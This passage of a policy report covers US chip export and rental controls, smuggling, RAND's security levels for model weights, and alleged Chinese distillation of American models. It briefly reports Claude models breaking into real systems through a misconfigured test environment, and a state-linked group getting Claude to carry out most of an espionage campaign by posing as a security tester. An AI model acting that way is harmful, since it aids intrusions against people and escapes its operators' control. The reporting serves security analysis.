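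A developer could also rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unrelated data centres. It would struggle to use them for one large training run, because BIS counts data centres that share work together towards the limit. But it could run separate experiments at each site, and experiments took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. To stop this, BIS would have to learn about many small contracts.

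The limit is low by earlier standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much TPP every year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but the roughly 750 H100s within the rental limit need only about one megawatt, including their servers and cooling. The Commerce Department approved 880,000 chips for direct sale to China, more than 1,100 times the number in the rental limit. Both sales and rentals depend on licences, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on how many BIS grants.

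### Whether BIS has the legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports of goods, software and technology. A Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia receives none of these, only the results of the chip's calculations. BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, a position that goes back nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

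BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it the power to control remote access to chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026), but the Senate has not. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule.

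BIS gets around the problem by controlling the chips instead of the rental service. When a data centre starts using its chips for a prohibited customer, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips within the country, which the law does cover. This seems easier to defend for new shipments, since export licences have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods. It is hard to justify for chips that a data centre bought legally years ago and hasn't moved since. WilmerHale also points out that the rule doesn't say which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

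BIS claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. Its 2023 rule covered exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now says this includes any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. It wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves. BIS's position is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice and its support for new legislation, and Morrison Foerster calls its claims about past deployments contestable.

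The text of the rule also doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in a Virginia data centre, because a chip that has never left the country hasn't legally been exported. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Remote Access Security Act is meant to extend export controls to some foreign use of chips located in the United States.

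### Smuggling

Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that banned chips worth $1 billion entered China within months in 2025 despite the controls. At about $30,000 each, $1 billion would buy 33,000 H100s. A developer with all of them in a single cluster could do about 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. In practice, smugglers charge more and sell to many buyers, but the amount is still large enough to matter.

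In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people with illegally exporting Nvidia chips, and in March 2026 they charged three more with conspiring to divert servers to China. The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that was a major Nvidia customer. Commerce Department agents began investigating it in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Megaspeed's chip deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but nobody has established how many of the chips went to China.

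Clayton, the intelligence director, has confirmed that China got access to restricted chips, but only as something that "appears based on the facts alleged in the indictment", according to Cybernews' *US intel chief says Americans should be “proud” China gained access*. He didn't say which chips China had obtained, how many, or how it got them. He had also announced the March case when he was a federal prosecutor, so his statement probably adds little to what prosecutors had already alleged.

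### Whether the controls widen the lead

There is good evidence that Chinese developers have had too few chips during four years of export controls. Mint's *America's chip restrictions are biting in China* reported in November 2025 that shortages were so severe that the Chinese government had intervened in how SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, distributed its output. DeepSeek had delayed a model because it lacked chips. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the American frontier, but this does not show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how close they would be with as many chips as they wanted.

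The shortage also limits how many people can use a finished model. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it acknowledged complaints that the service was extremely slow. Mint suggests the shortage is one reason Chinese companies publish their models' weights, since foreign companies with more chips can then run the models for them. This kind of shortage could matter more in a race to AGI, since automated researchers would need chips too.

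Reports since November suggest that the gap may grow. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot, which rents most of its training compute and prefers foreign providers, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign access completely. It has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

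These reports rely on unnamed sources. The rule had been in force for only a week when they appeared, so it can't have caused most of the delay. One source partly blamed American companies' measures against distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one, often to make up for a shortage of chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that these measures would affect minor releases first, while the loss of foreign compute would greatly affect the large training runs behind flagship models. If he is right, the rule's main effects won't appear until 2027.

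Slower releases would increase the lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. A developer falls another month behind for every month it doesn't release a model, so its average lag is three months longer than on release day if it releases every six months, and six months longer if it releases every 12. Going from six months to 12 would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, though China's overall lag would grow less if other companies released good models in between.

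Some companies would suffer more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do. Moonshot has started looking for compute in Europe, where it could stay under the limit at each site or use data centres that get a licence.

### Huawei and the cost of controls

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that export controls give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips and deprive American companies of sales. He wanted to sell China a version of Blackwell so that Nvidia could compete with Huawei, the main Chinese supplier of AI chips. An opinion column in Hindustan Times makes a similar case for the rental market that BIS has just restricted. According to the column, renting drew Chinese customers away from domestic chips, and because the data centres were in friendly countries,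 the United States might have been able to see what Chinese developers were doing.

Some evidence supports this. In September 2023, Huawei surprised American officials with a phone that contained a more advanced SMIC chip than they had thought the controls would allow. DeepSeek and Z.AI are now adapting their software to Huawei's Ascend chips. This takes months, and Nvidia will find it harder to win back a company that has done it.

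China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips before 2022, and Huawei is limited by production rather than demand. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Saif Khan, who worked on the controls in the Biden administration, told Mint that Chinese production could be five times as high and still fall far short of what the country needed. If Chinese factories can already sell every chip they make, Nvidia's sales to China mostly add to the country's compute, at least in the short run.

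Nvidia can bear the sales it has lost in China because of export controls. It earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, a small fraction of its revenue, and has told investors to expect no further sales there.

It is harder to say how long China's shortage will last. VOA quotes Triolo as calling 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Chan expects the controls to widen the gap in the near term and make China less dependent on foreign chips later. That would benefit the United States on balance if AGI arrives within a few years and a lead then is decisive, as supporters of the race argument believe. If AGI is 15 years away, the controls may have helped create a strong competitor by then.

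### The bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was preparing to add stricter controls to the defence bill it has passed every year for decades. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate and House leaders had agreed to include three bills.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Lau and colleagues had described the ban as permanent a few days earlier. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the original version would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences, and that a House committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2. If the remote-access provisions become law, they would give BIS a firmer legal basis for at least part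 of its November rule.

The MATCH Act would restrict the chipmaking machines that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to China, after a period of negotiation with allied governments. An earlier version would have banned these companies from servicing some of the machines China already has, but the current one only requires them to get permission. The ban could have reduced Huawei's output quickly, since complex machines need regular maintenance.

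The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of exported advanced chips. One method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server whose location is known. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, too close to be in a data centre in China. A slow answer is weaker evidence of location, because the network may be busy.

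Nvidia and other companies had said tracking chips might not be technically feasible. But on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can locate its chips. Tracking would make smuggling harder, but it wouldn't detect rentals, because a customer in Beijing can use a chip without moving it from where it is supposed to be.

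## Protecting model weights from foreign spies and hackers

Export controls limit how much compute a rival has for training its own models, but they don't stop it from copying an American model. The weights of a frontier model take up perhaps two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second data-centre link can send in 27 minutes.

The best-known study of this threat is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It focuses on weights because they embody a developer's spending on data, algorithms and compute. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which exclude years of earlier research and failed experiments. Training runs have since grown, and Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Leading developers now spend billions of dollars a year, and a thief who takes the weights gets the finished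 model without paying for its development.

### What a thief still lacks

To run a stolen model, a thief needs chips and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The architecture isn't much of an obstacle. RAND points out that an engineer can remember it, and that a thief might work it out from the weights. One copy doesn't need many chips either, since two terabytes of weights fit into the memory of 32 H100s, or four servers.

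Running millions of copies of a model is much harder. According to a July 2026 United Nations report cited by Mint, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. At that ratio, China could run only a fifth as many copies of the same model as the United States.

The thief also lacks the know-how to build the next model, because the weights don't include the training data, the code or the records of failed experiments. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, stealing the best American model would gain them about seven months, but after that they would have to improve the model themselves or steal another. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats this know-how as a separate target that is harder to protect, since it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a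 screen can reveal some of it.

However, a stolen model that can do AI research well could supply much of the missing know-how. In the earlier example of a tenfold speed-up, a follower four months behind ended up 40 months of ordinary progress behind. If it stole the automated researcher after one month, it would be level with the leader. With fewer chips it would then start to fall behind again, so chip controls still matter after a theft, but it would be far closer to the leader than if it had stolen nothing.

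### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and identified 38 types of attack, including stolen passwords, software flaws, bribed employees, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins. The list also includes distillation, which needs no break-in. Attackers have already used most of the 38 against real organisations. RAND then defined five security levels, each named for the attackers it should stop.

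| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
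| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A lab can't make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another, because a thief needs only one way in. For example, excellent software security does little to stop a thief who bribes an employee with access.

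Hardware limits on outgoing data can slow theft because model weights are so large. If a data centre sends its customers a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, it needs to send only four megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief who took over the whole connection would need almost six days to remove two terabytes. A thief who used only 1% of the connection to avoid notice would need more than a year and a half. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about this measure. Some thought it would be extremely useful and cause little disruption, while others thought it would be ineffective and seriously harm legitimate work.

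SL5 is much stricter, with protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. The weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when the model is serving users. The lab makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers, and it mathematically verifies key hardware components.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stopped half of all attacks, an attacker would get through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time. Even with eight layers, an attacker who made 100 separate attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once, so a lab also has to notice failed attacks and respond to them. The layers also may not be independent, for example if one administrator has the keys to several of them.

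In 2024 RAND concluded that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of its experts disagreed with the levels. A few thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt to turn the top level into a standard that data centres can follow. The standard has 43 controls and aims to protect against leading states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, which a lab has to plan years ahead.

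### Where the labs stand in 2026

In the talk *Security*, one of the people behind the SL5 standard says that no lab publicly states its security level and that some weights are still on researchers' own computers, which would fall short of RAND's benchmark for SL2. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies higher, at roughly SL3. Neither estimate comes from a published audit, but both imply that a determined state could probably steal a frontier model.

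Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it can't promise any particular level of protection against future attackers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found measures to protect weights in 11 companies' policies, so developers broadly agree that theft is a problem. They have promised much less about stopping states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an outside assessment, found that the highest security level in Google DeepMind's plans was SL4, which applied only to AI that could fully automate AI research.

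The same assessment found that Anthropic was the only lab that said it wanted to protect its weights from states, but that it didn't seem on track to do so in time. Anthropic has since rewritten its safety policy, and the 2026 version separates the company's own plans from measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Saying so is more honest than making a promise it might not keep, but it means no leading American lab has a firm commitment to protect its weights from foreign states.

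Anthropic thinks its AI might be able to automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its roadmap sets 1 July 2027 as the target date for a broad hardening of its systems. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less on physical security. If AI research becomes largely automated in 2027, the weights will be most valuable to a rival a year or two before the SL5 standard's target date.

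Isolation can also fail through simple mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models broke into real computer systems because another company had misconfigured a test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. Anthropic now treats its own AI systems, as well as its employees, as possible insider threats.

### What the known cases prove

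There is no public proof that a foreign state has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. This lack of proof is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because RAND's national security experts said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the most capable states had never become public. Confirmed leaks have been less dramatic, as in 2023, when someone put the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online soon after Meta shared it with approved researchers.

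The clearest case of insider theft involved know-how. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. During that time, Ding was dealing with a Chinese start-up that wanted him as its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China.

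In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, ruling that prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that in September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts, and that Ding is appealing. The prosecution therefore proved theft by an employee, but not spying for a state. The case is still a bad sign for security, because one employee copied files for about a year from a company that invests heavily in protecting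 them.

In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Press reports a year later said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. They also said the company hadn't told the FBI because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, warned the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and others from stealing its secrets. No public evidence shows that China was behind this breach.

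Contractors caused a more recent breach. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few people at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key to Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks before an outside tip reached Anthropic in April 2026. They took no weights or customer data. But using a model is enough for many purposes, and RAND's security levels for weights barely cover that kind of access.

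Spies have also used AI models as ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude did 80–90% of the work. The attackers got Claude to help by telling it that the work was for a security company testing its defences. They broke into a small number of the targets.

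The attribution to China comes from Anthropic's own investigation, and no court has tested it. The operation shows why a state would want model weights, though it is not evidence that anyone can steal them. The attackers had to send their requests through Anthropic's service, so the company could see what they were doing and close their accounts. With the weights, they could have run Claude on their own computers and removed its safeguards.

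AI is also making attackers more capable. Anthropic (2026), drawing on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that individuals can now carry out operations that once took the resources of a state. Stopping a criminal group that RAND's SL3 would have stopped in 2024 may soon require SL4. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses, but they have to fix nearly all of those weaknesses.

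Suspicions about Chinese intelligence also surround the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 11 November 2026. Press reports had said US officials suspected that a businesswoman close to him worked for Chinese intelligence. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, the company under investigation over possible chip smuggling. Huang told staff he had been unfaithful to his wife but named no one. Attack of the Fanboy's *Jensen Huang has resigned as the CEO of Nvidia* (2026) reports that he denied knowing of any alleged ties to the Chinese government. Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation in its filing or press release, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). The board opened an independent investigation and said it saw no reason to think company secrets or national security had been harmed, according to Outlook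 India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal*. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegation unsubstantiated. Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at Britain's MI6, told Mint that nobody had offered solid evidence either way about whether the woman was an agent.

### What governments can add

Intelligence agencies may learn that a foreign state is targeting a lab before the lab does. They can share the warning only with people who have clearance, so some of the lab's staff need clearances in advance. Agencies also need labs to tell them about break-ins. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the law should count the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. If labs had to report break-ins promptly, agencies could warn other labs and check for themselves whether a hacker worked for a foreign government.

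Governments can also vet staff more thoroughly than companies can. A company can check a criminal record or call a previous manager, but it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts. Governments can also offer guarded land for data centres and experience of running buildings that hold top-secret material.

Agencies that break into foreign networks could test a lab's defences by trying to break into its network too. They know of software flaws that commercial testers don't, and RAND asks for this kind of experience from SL4 upwards. But an agency might be reluctant to use its best methods, because once the lab fixes a flaw and tells the software's maker, the agency can no longer use it against foreign targets.

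In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. Voluntary help might not be enough, since a lab that spends heavily on security could lose ground to one that doesn't. Another RAND study, of how governments enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries, found that such rules need a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, compliance checks and a way to enforce them. The White House accord with AI companies is voluntary, so it lacks at least a means of enforcement.

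Government involvement has risks. Several US intelligence agencies are among RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. Labs may also hesitate to give the government deeper access after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They would more readily accept security help from an agency that didn't also negotiate over how the military may use their models.

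### Slower research, fewer foreigners and less scrutiny

Strict security slows research down. Researchers would have to wait for approvals, do without outside software and work in rooms without phones. Some of RAND's experts said a lab can't protect its weights without limiting access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this was neither necessary nor feasible.

If these security measures slowed a leader's research by 20%, the leader would lose 2.4 months of progress every year. A rival seven months behind that kept up its old pace would catch up in just under three years. A lab would therefore have to weigh this steady loss against the risk of losing its whole lead in one theft. Better software could reduce the loss by letting researchers use weights without being able to copy them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states the aim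 of reaching SL5 while keeping labs productive. The slowdown may also shrink as AI systems do more of the research, since they can work inside an isolated network with little need for the internet.

Vetting could drive away researchers the United States depends on. Most of the Chinese-origin researchers in Qian's figures have stayed at American institutions, but many might leave if security rules kept them away from the best models. The United States made this mistake in 1950, when it revoked the security clearance of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen over suspected communist ties. Five years later he went to China, where he led its missile programme. Excluding people by nationality would also miss Americans who sell secrets. Checking individuals and limiting what any one person can copy would probably do more good with less harm.

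Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a lab is safe. Anthropic, for example, removes details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and readers can't tell whether the missing parts are reassuring. Safety testing conflicts less with secrecy, because evaluators can work inside the lab and query a model without being able to copy it. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators, though every evaluator with deep access is one more person to vet. Publishing research is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because sharing a safety method may help every developer make safer AI but may also reveal how the lab trains its models.

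### Whether better security makes a race worse

Some critics of racing worry that strong security gives governments more reason to race. If rivals can steal every new model within weeks, a state gains little from being first and has less reason to spend heavily on it. If the state can keep its weights secret, it might hold a lead for years. Its rivals would then have more to fear from losing, and those that can't steal a model may decide to sabotage it.

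This argument works only if the leader expects the thefts. A government that wrongly believes its labs are secure will race just as hard, and theft will then put its rivals right behind it. Companies would also keep competing for customers at home even if China had copies of their models. A leak would also spread beyond one rival. Once several states have copied a model, criminals and terrorists have more places to steal it from, and nobody can recall the copies.

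Poor security also takes away the option of slowing down. A leader with a secure seven-month lead could spend some of it on safety tests without being overtaken. A rival that has stolen the model can move ahead during any pause, and might skip the tests.

Under either view, model weights are worth protecting from criminals, terrorists and disgruntled employees, because none of them would be a better custodian of a dangerous model. The case against security applies mainly to SL4 and SL5, which are meant to stop states. Even at those levels, weak security seems a poor way to discourage a race, since it relies on governments admitting that they can't keep secrets. A leader that wants to reassure its rivals can let them verify limits on how it uses its AI without giving them the weights.

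## Copying by query: the US advisory on distillation of September 2026

Even if a model's weights are perfectly secure, a rival can copy the model through distillation. The rival asks a strong model (the teacher) questions and trains a weaker one (the student) on the answers.

Suppose a developer wants its model to solve harder geometry problems. It sends 10,000 of them to the teacher and asks for full working. It checks the final answers by computer, discards the solutions with wrong answers and trains the student on the rest, perhaps 7,000. The student learns to predict each solution word by word, as it first did with text from the web. If this goes well, the student can use the methods in those solutions on new problems.

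Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did something similar in 2024, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents that NDTV published. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba had trained that model on about 18 trillion tokens, so it was already very capable, and the new examples added very little data.

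Distillation can produce large gains. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports results from training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from American frontier companies' models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3.43%, so nearly all of the gain came from the worked steps. On MATH, a harder set, its score rose to only 12–16% with worked solutions and 11% with final answers alone.

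Meta's own tuned version of the same small model scores about 78% on GSM8K, so the copied solutions probably brought out an ability the student mostly had already. They helped much less where the student was weak.

### What the US agencies allege

The US government made its case in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies released it on 8 September, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

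The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They allege that these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, over millions of exchanges, and used resellers and other intermediaries to hide their identities. They say distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

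The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core. This inference is weak because the scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but little about how much the data improved their models.

At least one detail in the advisory is also wrong as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They have a stronger case for calling DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, since it leaves out the cost of getting the data.

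Chinese government documents give some support to the claim about awareness. Reuters found that they encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, and that eight agencies included it in a manufacturing policy in January 2026. But the documents don't tell companies to distil American models.

The agencies advise American AI companies to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, to share what they find with other developers and cloud providers, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altering answers could backfire, because a company that wrongly suspects an honest customer would be selling that customer worse answers without saying so. Developers can also show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. *The Distillation Game* found that a student model trained on summaries still learns something from them, but less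 than it would from the full reasoning.

### Anthropic's counts

Most of the public numbers come from Anthropic, which doesn't offer Claude in China. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign by Alibaba, Tom's Hardware reported. In September, Anthropic published higher figures, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) breaks down by company.

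| Anthropic's report | Exchanges it attributes to each company |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million, DeepSeek 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba 151 million, Moonshot 23 million, DeepSeek 12.1 million, Z.AI 3.4 million |

The September figures cover May to July at most, and DeepSeek's covers only 14 days. Some of the increase since February may come from better detection, so the table doesn't show how fast distillation itself grew.

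Anthropic traced the February campaigns through network addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The companies wanted more than answers to copy. DeepSeek, for example, had Claude grade responses, and a developer can use such grades to reward its own model for good work. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model.

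Anthropic isn't a neutral source, since it competes with these companies and has long supported export controls. Its counts of exchanges come from its own records, and an exchange can be anything from a one-line answer to a long piece of code. Some of the exchanges began as ordinary customer requests. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 of its own users' questions to Claude in ten days, showed those users Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's, and used the exchanges for training.

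This arrangement also let an American company see what Moonshot's customers were doing. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, a user who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese army asked whether a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally.

### How much of China's position distillation explains

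An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Reuters also reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The copied text is small compared with the data used to train a model. If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, Alibaba would have collected about 150 billion tokens. It trained Qwen3, its 2025 generation of models, on about 36 trillion, or 240 times as many. Even at 10,000 tokens per exchange, the copied text would be only about 4% of that total. A developer therefore still has to do nearly all of the initial training, which uses the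 most data and gives a model its basic abilities. Distillation helps mainly with the later training that teaches a model to reason, write code and use tools.

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from that later stage, but Chinese developers have made advances of their own there. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) cites DeepSeek's R1, which owed its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and Moonshot's work on getting many AI agents to cooperate. Fedasiuk expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without ending it.

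Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. The three agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it, while Moonshot has said K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. Both claims could be true. Anthropic published Fable 5's safety documentation on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 five weeks later, on 16 July. That is long enough to collect answers and fine-tune a model on them, but much too short to train a large model from scratch.

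Independent measurements could help settle such disputes, but they are at an early stage. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, tested whether an auditor can tell if one model learned from another. They trained some small models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then measured how well each could predict the teacher's reasoning. A model that predicts it unusually well was probably trained on it. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 2%, the test identified every distilled model.

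The study was small, with one teacher model and one type of student model. Real models learn from many sources, including web pages where other people have posted AI answers. A positive result also wouldn't show how much the copying helped. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, but those wouldn't show how much the copying helped either.

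Better evidence may come from what happens when copying gets harder. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Safeguards against distillation have slowed Moonshot and Z.AI, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times, and Moonshot has started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. This suggests that the companies depend quite heavily on distillation, though the chip shortage makes it hard to tell how much of the delay the safeguards caused.

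On this evidence, the agencies' word "core" seems too strong. Distillation probably does let Chinese developers stay closer to the frontier than they could alone, and it makes their progress a poor guide to how they would do without American models to learn from. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

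### House bill 8283 and the Entity List

Distillation is not in itself illegal, and American developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. When US Commerce Department officials complained about it to Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, the regulators defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific.

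It is hard to say when that line has been crossed. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, but a customer who ignores this has broken a contract, and an American company would struggle to enforce it against a Chinese company that used a false name. American copyright generally requires a human author, so it may not protect a model's answers. It is also hard to call an answer a trade secret when the company sells it to anyone who asks. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale either.

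Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced House bill 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April. The Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The committee vote was 43 to 0, but neither chamber has passed the bill, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it, to give the United States more time to develop AI safely.

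As introduced, the bill would give the government 180 days to work out which foreign companies have carried out "model extraction attacks" or sold attackers access through fraudulent accounts. The State Department would publish a list of the attackers, and the president could freeze their American property. Officials would also have to vote on whether to add companies caught after that first assessment to the Entity List. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would close a loophole in chip export controls.

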